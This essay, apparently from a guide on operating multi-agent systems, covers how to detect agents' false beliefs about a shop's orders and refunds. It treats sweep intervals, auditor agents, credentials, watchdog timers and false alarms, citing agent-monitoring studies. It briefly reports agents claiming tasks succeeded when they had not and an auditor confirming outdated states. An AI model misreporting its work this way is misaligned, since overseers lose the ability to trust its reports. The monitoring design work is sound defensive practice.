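The provider's ledger stopped responding after the sweep had checked 56 of 70 payment claims, so the next sweep should start with the remaining 14. OpenClaw's July version had a partial safeguard for this. Each checklist item could have its own interval, and the software updated an item's last-run time only after the heartbeat completed its normal reply, so an item stayed due if the reply didn't complete. But a completed reply doesn't prove that the agent carried out the check.

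### How often to sweep

Frequent sweeps cost more but find drift sooner. Let c be the cost of one sweep, T the number of hours between sweeps, λ the number of new drifts per hour, and h the harm that each drift does per hour until a sweep finds it. The sweeps cost c/T per hour. A drift can begin at any moment between two sweeps, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next one and does harm of hT/2. With λ new drifts per hour, the total is

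cost per hour = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The minimum is where the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose one of the shop's sweeps costs $0.50, a new drift appears every 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and each drift costs $5 per hour. The best interval is then √(2 × 0.50 / 0.10) = √10, or about 3.2 hours.

| Interval | Sweeps, $ per hour | Undetected drift, $ per hour | Total, $ per hour |
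|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 3.2 hours | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 24 hours | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

With these figures, sweeping at OpenClaw's default interval of thirty minutes would cost more than three times as much as necessary. That interval would be right if each drift cost $200 per hour, or if a sweep cost just over one cent.

An operator can only estimate λ and h, but the estimates can be rough. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in λ changes the interval by only a factor of two, and an interval twice or half the best one raises the total cost by 25%.

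A sweep can also miss a drift, for example because it reads a copy of the database that lags behind. If each sweep finds a given drift with probability d, independently of the others, the drift waits T/2 on average for the first sweep and then through an average of 1/d − 1 further intervals. The mean delay is

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

At d = 0.8, the average detection delay is 0.75T instead of 0.5T. The best interval becomes √(c/(0.75λh)), or about 2.6 hours, and the cost rises to $0.39 per hour. These figures assume that each sweep's chance of missing a drift is independent of the others. If every sweep misses a drift for the same reason, sweeping more often won't catch it.

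The same formula helps to choose between a full pass and a sample. Suppose the shop checks 50 randomly chosen claims every 47 minutes, for a quarter of the price of a full pass. It spends as much per hour as it would on a full pass every 3.2 hours. Each sweep has a 25% chance of including a given claim, so the mean delay before a drift is found is 3.5 intervals, or about 2.8 hours. With full passes, the mean delay is 1.6 hours. It is also 1.6 hours if the shop checks the four quarters of the list in rotation, because every claim is checked every 3.2 hours. Rotation therefore finds drift sooner than random sampling, on average, though a random sample is useful for estimating how many claims are false.

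Claims can also have different intervals. Suppose half of the drifts concern payments and cost $9 per hour each, while the rest cost $1, so the average is still $5. If checking the payment claims once costs $0.20 and checking everything else costs $0.30, the best intervals are 2.1 hours for payments and 7.7 hours for the rest. The total cost falls from $0.32 to $0.27 per hour. Other things being equal, a claim whose drift does nine times the harm is best checked three times as often.

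All of this assumes that harm grows steadily with time. That may be true when a customer is waiting for a refund, but if an agent mistakenly issues a second refund of 40 euros, the whole loss occurs at once. A sweep prevents that loss only if it runs after the agent forms the false belief and before the payment goes out.

### A related law for work in steps

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a similar rule for an agent that works through a chain of steps. Each step fails with probability ε. After every k steps, a perfect checker examines the segment at a price of c_v model calls. If it finds an error, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the whole segment. For a chain of n steps, the expected cost is

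(n/k) · (k + c_v) · (1 − ε)^(−k)

A run of n steps with a check every k steps has n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment takes k calls plus the check, which is equivalent to c_v calls. If each step fails with probability ε, a segment needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. When ε and c_v are small enough, the overhead per step is about c_v/k + εk calls, which is smallest when k is about √(c_v/ε).

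The sweep formula has a 2 under the root that the segment formula lacks, so the sweep interval is longer by a factor of √2. The formulas differ because a drift that begins between two sweeps does harm only until the next sweep, half an interval later on average, whereas a failed segment loses all k steps wherever the error occurred.

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra with a task of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. The model failed at about 4.9% of steps. A program checked the results without error, and each check was counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The intervals that used the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as the formula had predicted. The match at 16 calls per check is weak evidence, because the formula's totals for intervals of 8 and 16 steps are within 1% of each other.

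The analysis also shows that if the work a check takes is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the agent should check after every step. This applies to the part of a sweep that reads new log entries, because each entry has to be read once no matter how often the sweeps run. Only the work repeated in every sweep, such as loading the instructions and rereading the 200 claims, belongs in c.

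### Fixed intervals or events

Triggering checks by events instead of on a schedule might avoid many useless checks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on desktop tasks from OSWorld and website tasks from WebArena. The system used a small, cheap model and called a larger one when needed.

In the event-driven version, two small classifiers read the agent's stated reasons and actions after each step. When one detected that the agent was stuck, the larger model took the next step. When the other detected that the agent had reached a milestone, the larger model compared screenshots from before and after to judge whether the work was still on course. In the fixed version, the larger model checked every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the reported result is the best of the three settings.

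| Benchmark | Fixed interval: success, cost per task | Event-driven: success, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 55.1%, $0.07 | 58.2%, $0.05 |
| WebArena | 52.5%, $0.24 | 58.8%, $0.21 |

The event-driven version was cheaper and more successful on both OSWorld and WebArena. The difference in success on OSWorld is about 11 of some 360 tasks and could be due to chance. On WebArena, it is about 50 of some 810 tasks. Wei and colleagues attribute this gap to WebArena's shorter tasks, which take about ten steps, so a fixed check easily comes too early or too late. The two versions also differed in more than timing, because only the event-driven one had the classifier for stuck agents.

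An event can trigger a check only if something detects it. The classifier for stuck agents found 92% of the cases that a larger model had labelled, but the milestone classifier found only 65%, and about 40% of its signals were wrong. Some of these errors are due to unclear labels, since two labelling runs by GPT-5.2 agreed on only about 77% of milestones.

The checks in this experiment assessed task progress and did not compare the agent's beliefs with a source of truth. If the orders agent had booked a courier for the cancelled order 4411, its text would have looked like routine progress, and the screenshots would have shown a successful booking. The experiment supports checking at points where mistakes are likely, but it doesn't show that such checks can replace sweeps when the change happens outside the agent's own run.

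### When to check before acting

The best time to check a belief behind a payment or shipment is just before the action, but checking every belief before every action would take a lot of resources. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for a check depends on the action as well as the memory. A delivery address stored 60 days ago may be good enough for sending printed documents but not for valuable goods.

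The rule compares the expected loss from acting at once, checking first, and not acting. A check has value only if its result could change the decision. Otherwise, it uses resources without reducing the expected loss from that decision.

Suppose the chance that a stored address is wrong is 10%. Declining costs the shop $2 in delay, and a check costs $0.10 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The best choice then depends on how much the shop would lose if the parcel went to the wrong address:

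- Below about $5, the agent should ship without checking.
- Between about $5 and $154, it should check first.
- Above $154, it should decline without checking.

In the last case, the address still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong after the check confirms it. With a possible loss of $154, that risk costs $1.88 on average. Once the price of the check is added, the shop gains nothing over declining for $2. A perfect check costing less than $1.80 would remove this upper limit.

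Wang and colleagues built a gate that applies the rule and tested it on 640 simulated cases with three repetitions each. The gate identifies which beliefs an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and chooses checks one at a time. Its mean cost of checking was 1.219 units, 33.9% less than the 1.843 units for a version with a fixed policy. On the study's main measure, neither version let a harmful action through, and both allowed every safe one.

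The gate proceeded in only 44% of cases, compared with 39% for the fixed policy. Both rates reflect a harsh test, in which always proceeding was harmful in two thirds of cases. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, a simplified gate reduced checking costs by 21.3% but was slightly worse at completing tasks and allowing safe actions.

The gate complements a sweep because it checks only actions that change something. It could stop the courier booking for order 4411 just before it is made, but it would not catch the missing refund for order 4403.

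### Overhead, logging and storage

A sweep run by a language model can use far more tokens than the comparison requires. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens when it includes the full conversation and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens with the full conversation and at most 240,000 with fresh sessions. If the same change made a sweep 20 times cheaper, it would be worth running more often. In the shop, the price of a sweep would fall from $0.50 to $0.025, and the best interval between sweeps would fall from 3.2 hours to about 42 minutes.

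The command-line tool overstated the cost of the four-day trial. It reported a bill of $196.60, but cheap models had processed 92% of the tokens recorded in the raw logs. According to Tencent Cloud Developer, more than 80% of the code was for running and monitoring the agents rather than for the agents' work, and almost every crash began in that code.

Checks also take computing time from the system they monitor. In *Eleven Failure Modes from 90 Days of Agent Ops in Production*, Junee describes a routine that looked for idle agents by running 20 commands one after another. The gateway could do nothing else while they ran, so it missed its heartbeat and a watchdog restarted it. The routine then began again, which led to four restarts in 24 hours. To remedy this, Junee limited how much the routine could do in one pass and ran the commands in the background. A sweep of 200 claims needs similar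 limits, particularly if it reads a database that customers are using.

Logs are the other large expense. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that a bank whose agents take on new clients would find it impractical to store and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call, though they give no price. They recommend monitoring high-risk agents more closely and recording selectively, as network engineers do when they log one packet in a thousand.

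A sweep can use a small sample of the agents' reasoning, but it needs a complete list of refunds.

A light first check can also reduce the computation needed for analysis. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for forbidden content from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full analysis only on what it flagged. Neither figure includes the time people spend reviewing alarms. Those classifiers look for policy violations, so the percentages don't apply to detecting false beliefs, but the same design can be used there, for example by comparing row versions first and reading only the rows that have changed.

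The results of a sweep take up little space. If each result fills 500 bytes, the shop's 200 claims produce 100 KB per sweep, or less than 1 MB a day at the 3.2-hour interval. Badly designed checks can store more. OpenClaw warns against monitoring services that send test requests to the chat address, because each request starts a full agent session. One request every 15 minutes creates about 96 sessions a day of 4 to 22 KB each. That is at most about 2 MB, but every session also includes a paid model call, and the sessions can eventually overflow the agent's context window. The correct address for monitoring responds immediately without calling a model, but the response shows only that the gateway is running.

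## A separate agent that audits the others

The shop's owner could give the sweep to an auditor agent, whose only task is to check the other agents' claims. The auditor would open the payment provider's ledger, find no refund for order 4403 and report the discrepancy, but it would not pay the refund. The coordinator could also do the sweep, but it wrote some of the 200 claims itself and relies on the rest for its daily report.

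### The argument for an auditor

The case for a fourth agent depends on four claims:

1. Agents miss some of their own false beliefs.
2. An agent that starts with a fresh context and reads the systems itself can find those beliefs.
3. The auditor's mistakes differ enough from those of the agents it checks.
4. The harm that the auditor prevents exceeds its cost.

The false successes Advani counted and the uncritical self-reviews Park and Choi observed support the first claim. It is less certain that an auditor's mistakes differ enough from those of the agent it audits, because two agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty record can make the same mistake.

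Whether the auditor is worth its cost depends on how long drift would last without it. Call this time L, in hours. In the symbols of the sweep formula, drift without an auditor costs λhL per hour. At the best interval T, the sweeps and the drift that remains between them cost λhT/2 each, or λhT together. The auditor therefore pays for itself if

L > T = √(2c/(λh))

In the shop, T is about 3.2 hours. A missing refund that nobody would notice until the customer complained a week later easily justifies the auditor, but a wrong entry that the owner would notice within two hours does not. If each sweep has only an 80% chance of finding a given drift, L has to exceed 3.9 hours. The formula leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, and λ and h are guesses until the shop has counted its own errors.

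### What a fresh context and separate access add

An auditor that starts with a fresh context doesn't inherit the first agent's mistaken conclusions, and if it has its own access to the system, it can find evidence missing from the first agent's transcript. For order 4403, a fresh context alone might not help, because an auditor reading only the log could also mistake the provider's reply "accepted" for a completed refund.

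*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Manage-Execute-Audit loop that splits a long task into up to 25 rounds. A manager with no access to the computer keeps a list of what is done and writes a contract for the next subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits. An executor then works on the subtask in a fresh context for up to 30 minutes, and an auditor has up to five minutes to inspect the result.

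The auditor receives the contract, the task state, any earlier audit reports that the contract cites, and the executor's summary, but not the executor's transcript or reasoning. It may use the summary to find files or windows, but it has to base its verdict on its own inspection. It reports the subtask as complete, incomplete or blocked, and the integrity of the work as clean, suspect or in violation. The manager marks an item completed only if a clean audit supports it.

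In one task, the evidence had to include an image of the Gantt view in Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs. The file was named after the Gantt view but showed the Grid view. A check that only confirmed the file existed would have missed the error, but the auditor rejected the image and the manager ordered a new one.

All the runs in this table used the model Qwen 3.7-Plus.

| Benchmark | Success, single agent → full loop | Tokens, relative to single agent | Auditor's share of the loop's tokens |
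|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks with windows and command line | 51.8% → 80.7% | 2.3 times | 19.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | 2.8% → 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) | 24.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 69.7% → 77.2% | 0.76 times | 38.1% |

The Terminal-Bench gain is smaller than the WeaveBench gain but was graded more reliably, because Terminal-Bench checks results with hidden tests, while WeaveBench uses a language model as the grader. On OSWorld, the loop could use the command line and the single agent could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's effect. Ma and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 OSWorld tasks, where full successes rose from 7 to 12 with the loop. The abstract gives these results as 20.0% and 34.3%, which would fit 35 tasks. Two tasks that the single agent had fully completed scored zero with the loop.

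These results measure completed tasks, not how many false beliefs the auditor found. The loop also added a manager, fresh contexts and repeated rounds, and Ma and colleagues did not run it without the auditor, so the auditor's own effect is unknown. Luo and colleagues did run a test without their Belief Sentinel, but the Sentinel never reads the system itself, so that test doesn't show the effect of an auditor that does. A direct test would plant false beliefs and vary the auditor's context and access separately. Until somebody runs one, the Airflow case shows that such an auditor can catch a false belief, but not how often it does.

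As the table shows, the auditor used 29% to 89% as many tokens as an entire single-agent run, depending on the benchmark. On 17 game tasks, the whole loop roughly tripled token use with Qwen but cut it by a third with Opus 4.7. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

The auditor can also be wrong. When a user supplied new information during a task but the old evidence remained, the auditor sometimes confirmed an outdated state. If the manager misread the task, the auditor could apply the wrong criteria and confirm a wrong answer. On Terminal-Bench's data-science tasks, successful runs fell from 19 to 16 out of 24. Luo and colleagues object that the design depends on verifiable intermediate results, so it is less suited to tasks where progress consists of uncertain inferences. In the shop, it would work better for checking whether order 4411 awaits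 shipment than whether a customer is content.

### Designs that watch behaviour, status or fitness

Other designs give the auditor less access to the systems in question. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) presents a supervisor that reads another agent's log and proposes repairs. Gosmar and colleagues include sentinels, agents that watch other agents, in the Agent Status Protocol. Two practitioners describe their own systems. *I Built a Multi-Agent System That Audits Its Own Agents*, by tensormill, covers a team of ten agents called Team Olimpo, and *When AI Reviews AI*, by barnickle.dev, covers a reviewer for agents that play characters in a game.

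| Design | Reads | Runs | May change | Reports to | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHorizon-Harness | The environment itself | After every round | Nothing | The manager | Three benchmarks, without a separate test of the auditor |
| VIGIL | The agent's log | When an operator starts it | One section of the agent's instructions | The operator, with a proposed patch | One synthetic agent, 12 events |
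| Agent Status Protocol | Messages between agents, status data | While the agents run | An agent's governance status | A supervising agent and dashboards | None, since it is a proposal |
| Team Olimpo | Qualification tests, then daily work | Before an agent starts work, then continuously | An agent's permission to work | Files that the operator can open | The operator's own counts |
| barnickle.dev | Logged conversations | When the operator starts it | Nothing | The operator | One review of 44 interactions |

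VIGIL reads up to 500 recent events, typically from the last 24 hours. Fixed rules turn each event into an emotion label with an intensity, so a success becomes relief and a delay becomes anxiety. Cruz uses the labels to score failures and does not mean that the software has feelings. The intensity halves every 12 hours, and strong frustration or anxiety counts as a fault that needs repair.

The test agent set reminders for users. In all 12 cases, it told the user that the reminder was set when the server had not yet confirmed it, with an average lag of 97 seconds. VIGIL proposed that the agent wait for the server's receipt before telling the user, and after this change the agent sent no early messages. The lag also fell to 8 seconds, although waiting for a receipt would not by itself make a server faster.

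VIGIL could find this false success because the log held both the messages and the receipts. The fault with order 4403 shows only in the provider's ledger, so VIGIL would have nothing to score. Fading scores also work poorly for false beliefs. If VIGIL applies its fault threshold of 0.4 to the faded score, a fault with an intensity of 0.9 falls below it after about 14 hours, even if the refund is still missing.

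In the Agent Status Protocol, sentinels read the messages between agents and look for signs of injected instructions, invented facts or leaked data. They can also use status patterns, such as an agent that reports itself healthy while others record timeouts when they call it. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a sentinel first set the suspect agent's status to "under review" with a short reason code. A supervising agent then compares this alert with others, may question the suspect, and quarantines it, reduces its permissions or clears it. The suspect cannot clear itself. The protocol's messages leave out the content of the agents' exchanges, so an auditor in the shop would have to send the ledger evidence for order 4403 by another route.

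Team Olimpo bases its scheme on how drug manufacturers qualify equipment. Each agent has to pass a design review, a check of its environment, tests that include failures, and a trial on real tasks. After that, the system suspends an agent if its deviation rate exceeds 40%. These checks test whether an agent is fit for its job, but an agent could stay far below the limit while holding a false belief about order 4403. The post reports more than 777 completed handoffs between agents but not how many errors the audits found.

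The barnickle.dev reviewer sends Claude logged replies and the document that defines each character, and asks it to look for eight named kinds of failure. The reviewer found a loop in which an agent had answered a copy of its own message, which nobody had noticed because the answer made sense. Since the reviewer mainly compares replies with how the character should behave, it detects behavioural drift better than false beliefs about a system.

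Gas Town, Steve Yegge's program for running many coding agents at once, has patrol agents. According to *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, Witnesses nudge stuck agents and Dogs run background work. A nudge may restart an idle agent, but the billing agent believes its work on order 4403 is finished, so it is not stuck. Yegge put throughput first, and in his post *Welcome to Gas Town* he accepts that agents fix some bugs two or three times and lose other fixes. A sweep of the task list might catch both problems.

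In *Welcome to Gas City*, Yegge (2026) says that by May 2026 he had moved all his work from Gas Town to a successor. In August, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself. Yegge also said that it broke down with Claude Opus 4.7, which kept finding something else to change in Gas Town instead of starting real work. These are one operator's impressions, and they concern the agents' behaviour more than their beliefs.

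### Plain code or a language model

An auditor can do some checks without a language model. Code that compares two database fields uses very little compute, gives the same answer each time, and is short enough for a person to read. But some claims have no field to compare. To check "the supplier agreed to replace the damaged stock", a language model or a person has to read an email and decide whether "we'll see what we can do" amounts to an agreement.

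In a pilot study, Afoud and Wu (*VReAct*, 2026) separated the two kinds of check, which they call gates and judges. A gate is a fixed check in ordinary code, and a judge is a model call that answers a single question. An agent running on a small model with 8 billion parameters answered questions that each required four linked lookups. The pilot covered 47 runs on only five questions.

| Check | Rejections | Corrections | Extra cost |
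|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 24 | 8 | None |
| Judges | 3 | 1 | One model call each |

A correction means that the agent changed its answer after a rejection and the new answer passed, whether or not it was right. Eight of the nine corrections followed a rejection by a gate, but gates had far more opportunities, because judges ran in only one of the three set-ups that had gates and checked only outputs that the gates had passed. The agent corrected one in three of the outputs that gates rejected, and the same share of those that judges rejected.

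The best set-up with gates answered eight of ten questions, while the two without gates answered none. The ten were five questions asked twice, and the second pass repeated the first exactly, so the eight answers cover only four different questions. The set-ups with gates also had software that stopped the agent from repeating a tool call, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain much of the difference. The pilot supports starting with checks that take little compute, but it doesn't establish how much they contribute.

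The gates missed errors when every part of an answer looked valid but the combination was wrong. In one case, the agent had to identify the son of an Italian navigator. Its chain of lookups went wrong at the second step and then led to James Cook, but each result had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. In exploratory runs with larger models, the judge rejected fluent answers that the gates had missed and the evidence did not support.

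The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five because they could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. But a judge did catch an answer that was only a placeholder and had passed all seven answer gates. Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line gate for it. They recommend running a judge during development and writing a code check for each problem it catches repeatedly. Simple checks can also catch what a model misses. In the barnickle.dev review, Claude missed a truncated reply that the system's free checks flagged and that a simple check for incomplete sentences would have caught.

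### Dividing the 200 claims

In the shop, plain code can settle most of the status file.

| Claims about | Plain code | Auditor agent | Example for the auditor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 84 | 6 | The customer of order 4408 accepted a substitute |
| Payments and refunds | 66 | 4 | The refund for order 4415 covers everything the customer complained about |
| Tasks | 8 | 17 | The returns page reflects the new policy |
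| Files, processes and permissions | 14 | 1 | The backup instructions match the current script |
| Total | 172 | 28 | |

Order 4403 belongs in the first column because a program can look for a refund in the ledger. Most claims about tasks need the auditor because whether a task is "done" usually depends on what somebody wanted. If the owner gives a task a precise test, such as "the price list contains all 40 products", plain code can check it instead.

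Code can also help with the auditor's 28 claims. For order 4408, a program fetches the customer's emails with their dates, and the auditor decides whether the emails show consent. The auditor has to quote the passage it relies on, and the program confirms that the passage occurs in an email from that customer. This catches an invented quotation, but not a genuine one that the auditor has misunderstood.

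The division also affects how often the shop can afford to check. If a model-run sweep of 200 claims costs $0.50 and the cost is proportional to the number of claims, having the model check only 28 costs $0.07. Plain code checks the rest for almost nothing, so the best interval between sweeps falls from 3.2 hours to about 71 minutes.

### When the auditor fails

An auditor can stop without anybody noticing. The barnickle.dev system has a second pipeline that extracts new facts from the logs and combines them into updates. The combining step failed in four of five runs on the same data because malformed model output crashed the program that read it. VIGIL's diagnostic tool also crashed, because of a wrong argument in its own code. VIGIL reported the error and suggested a fix. Cruz calls this self-repair, but a person made the correction.

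The Agent Status Protocol requires sentinels to send heartbeats like any other agent, and the server waits 2.5 heartbeat intervals before it marks a silent agent as unreachable. An agent can also send a counter that rises with each completed step, and the server marks the agent as stalled if the counter stops. An auditor that repeatedly reads the same row would still raise the counter, so the audit also needs an overall time limit.

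The shop's most useful safeguard, which any sweep needs, is a timer outside the agents' software that raises an alarm if a finished report doesn't arrive on time. With reports every 3.2 hours, the protocol's factor of 2.5 would delay the alarm until eight hours after the last report. The shop could instead set the alarm for 30 minutes after a report is due. The timer should reject a report with an old date, or one whose matches, mismatches and unchecked claims don't add up to 200. When valid reports stop arriving, the billing agent could still answer questions but need the owner's approval for refunds. Gosmar and colleagues recommend a similar restriction for agents whose sentinel has disappeared.

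An auditor can also save effort by trusting a summary. Under one practitioner's instructions for a software auditor, published on Tessl, the auditor reads a short brief instead of the full specification, architecture and rules. It requests a new brief if the old one is missing, carries a warning or is older than the latest change in the project's folder. If the rules are kept in another folder, changing them would make the brief outdated without triggering a new one. In the shop, the auditor can use the status file to decide what to check, but it has to base its findings on the ledger, the database and the emails.

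Another part of the same practitioner's instructions on Tessl lets the auditor fix trivial faults itself, such as formatting and spelling. This saves a round trip, but the next audit has to check the auditor's work. The auditor can also change a system just by reading it. If it opens a customer's email and the mailbox marks the message as read, an orders agent that looks only for unread messages will miss it.

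So telling the auditor to change nothing is not enough. LongHorizon-Harness restricts the auditor's tools and watches the relevant files during the audit. If any of them change, the report cannot count as evidence that an item is complete. The shop can prevent many changes by giving the auditor a read-only database account, a payment key that cannot issue refunds, and mailbox access that does not mark messages as read. The auditor needs write access only to its report file. If it finds a mismatch, a small program can read the report and put a hold on the claim, so that no agent acts on it until somebody has decided on a repair.

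The auditor should have its own credentials, which no other agent uses. If it shares the billing agent's key, the provider's log cannot show which of them made a request, and revoking a faulty billing agent's key also stops the audit. The billing agent must not be able to write audit reports or remove claims from the list. In the Agent Status Protocol, the server rejects an event if the agent named in it does not match the credential, unless the sender has explicit permission to report on others. The draft leaves issuing and revoking these credentials to each deployment.

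### Where the checking ends

A second auditor could check the first, but it could stall or trust a summary in the same way, so it would need its own check. The chain of checks has to end with something the owner can verify without another agent.

A timer can check whether the audit ran and raise an alarm if it didn't. The timer can be a program of perhaps 50 lines that the owner or a developer can read in full and test by switching off the auditor. Because no alarm arrives if the timer itself fails, it should send a message every day even when all is well. The message should preferably include something the owner wants to read, such as the day's takings, so that the owner notices when it is missing.

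To check whether the audit was right, the owner has to look at a source of truth, for example by opening the provider's ledger once a week and checking five claims that the auditor passed against it. This is a weak test if errors are rare. If 2% of the passed claims are false, five random ones will include a false claim only about one week in ten. The owner can learn more by occasionally adding a false entry about a test order without telling the auditor. If the next report marks that entry as a match, the auditor either did not read the ledger or misread it.

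## False alarms

A checker can report drift where there is none. Someone then has to investigate, and a program that repairs mismatches automatically may replace a true belief with a false one. Repeated false alarms also make people slower to act on real drift.

### How a true belief raises an alarm

Many false alarms come from timing. Suppose a sweep copies the shop's status file at 11:00. At 11:03, the orders agent ships order 4425 and updates both the file and the database. The sweep reads the order's database row at 11:06, so it compares an old file entry with a new row.

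A cache, which stores recent answers to reduce repeated database queries, can make such a mismatch last longer. Uber recommends that entries in its CacheFront cache expire after five minutes by default. The cache can also store that a row does not exist, so a query may still return "not found" after the row is added. If the payment provider's ledger worked this way, a sweep could report a correct entry about a new refund as false. An alarm also comes too early if the difference has lasted less than the claim's allowance, which is 30 minutes for orders.

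In other cases, the checker misreads the claim or looks up the wrong object. Suppose a customer paid for an order with two cards, and the billing agent refunded 25 euros to one and 15 to the other. The agent correctly records "40 euros refunded", but a checker that searches the ledger for a single refund of 40 euros finds none and flags the entry as false.

A detector can raise a false alarm over a difference that is real but harmless or intended. The status file may list 12 lamps for sale while the database shows 17 in stock, because the owner is keeping five back for a trade fair. A customer may add a gift message to an order, which changes the row's version number but doesn't affect the courier booking. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests this distinction with paired scenarios in which a change either does or does not invalidate the agent's next action. Its benign-block rate measures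 how often a guard stops an action that was still right.

A harmless difference can meet the definition of drift, for example when an agent has the wrong gift message for a parcel that has already arrived. An alarm about it is accurate but useless. The shop should decide in advance whether to count such alarms as false, or its precision figures from different months won't be comparable.

### The base rate

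Suppose 2 of the shop's 200 claims are false. The sweep has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it wrongly flags 2% of the true claims. On average it raises 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real alarms and 198 × 0.02 ≈ 4 false ones, so its precision is only 31%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are false, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

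Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 34%. To reach 90% precision at the original recall, the shop would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, or one false alarm every five sweeps.

This formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson (2000) applied to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's hypothetical example is a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to 58%. If it catches them all but flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. The false-positive rate therefore limits such a detector far more than its recall does. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than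 measured them, but the argument holds as long as intrusions are rare. The shop's problem is easier because 1% of its claims are false, while only 0.002% of the records in Axelsson's example belong to intrusions.

If the shop suppressed no false alarms, it would get about 190 a day at 48 sweeps a day, and about 30 a day at one sweep every 3.2 hours. False alarms also change how often the shop should sweep. If a person needs five minutes for each alarm and earns $30 an hour, four false alarms per sweep add about $10 to the $0.50 cost of running it. Including that $10 in the sweep formula raises the best interval from 3.2 hours to 14.4.

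### Reading again before raising an alarm

A second read after a delay removes many alarms caused by timing. Meta (2022) does this in Polaris, a service that checks whether the company's caches agree with its databases. When a database value changes, Polaris receives a notice with the new value and its version number, then queries the caches as an ordinary client would. If a cache returns an older version, Polaris requeues the case and checks the same machine again. It reports only differences that remain after a set time, such as one, five or ten minutes.

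The delay also reduces the number of database queries. If a cache returns no value, it may have missed the update, or it may already reflect a later deletion. Only a database query can show which, and these queries are resource-intensive, so Polaris first waits to see whether the difference persists. The cache's reply also includes whether the cache has processed the notice, so Polaris can distinguish an update that is still on its way from an old value that will stay in the cache indefinitely.

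If a second read removes nine in ten of the shop's false alarms, about 0.4 remain per sweep and precision rises from 31% to 82%. The best interval between sweeps falls from 14.4 hours to about 5.5. But this works only if timing causes nearly all the false alarms, since the checker that looks for a single refund of 40 euros will miss it the second time too. The delay between reads must also be longer than any cache lifetime, and the checker has to reread the status file as well as the source.

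A second read delays real alarms and can suppress some of them. If two new drifts occur every 100 hours and each causes $5 of harm an hour, a 30-minute delay costs the shop about $0.05 per hour, on top of the $0.32 for sweeps and undetected drift. If each read independently misses 10% of real drifts, requiring two positive reads lowers recall from 90% to 81%.

Meanwhile, an agent may act on the false belief. To prevent this, the shop can put a hold on the claim at the first mismatch and still wait for the second before alerting the owner. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

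### Other ways to reduce false alarms

The shop can also avoid some timing errors by comparing snapshots, which are copies of the status file and the database taken at the same moment. Many databases can provide a consistent view of all their tables, but that view won't include the payment provider's ledger. For payments, the sweep can read the status file before and after reading the ledger, and defer any claim whose entry in the file changed in between. Claims that change often may then go unchecked for several sweeps, and a change made just after a snapshot won't be checked until the next one.

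Grouping repeated alarms reduces the number of messages the owner receives. If a faulty search causes the same four false alarms at each of 48 daily sweeps, the owner gets four messages a day instead of 192. But grouping can also suppress an alarm about a new fault. Suppose the owner dismisses an alarm about a 40-euro refund split between two cards, and the provider later reverses one of the payments. A program that groups alarms only by order number would suppress the new alarm. The program should also compare the values and reopen the case if any of them has changed since the dismissal.

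With severity levels, the detector can alert the owner immediately to a false belief about a refund and leave one about a product description for the daily report. This reduces interruptions but not the number of false alarms, and a low-severity alarm may wait too long if somebody has underestimated the harm.

Thresholds can differ by type of claim. A stock count might raise an alarm only if it is off by more than two items, whereas a refund has to match to the cent. A threshold loose enough to prevent false alarms can also miss most real errors. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed the runs of programming agents through a monitor that looks for repeated cycles of steps. At one setting the monitor raised no false alarms, but it caught only 11.3% of the failures.

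The shop should find out where its false alarms come from before changing thresholds. If plain code wrongly flags 0.5% of the 172 claims it checks, and the auditor agent wrongly flags 11% of the other 28, each sweep produces about four false alarms, one from the code and three from the auditor. Correcting the auditor's instructions would then help more than loosening every comparison of database fields.

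### Baselines that move

Some monitors compare a system with its own past instead of a source of truth. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks a measurement S over time and raises an alarm when

|S(t) − μ| > kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference period. With k = 3, a stable, normally distributed measurement triggers a false alarm in about 0.27% of readings. Even this low rate would produce a false alarm at about every second sweep if the shop kept a separate chart for each of its 200 claims.

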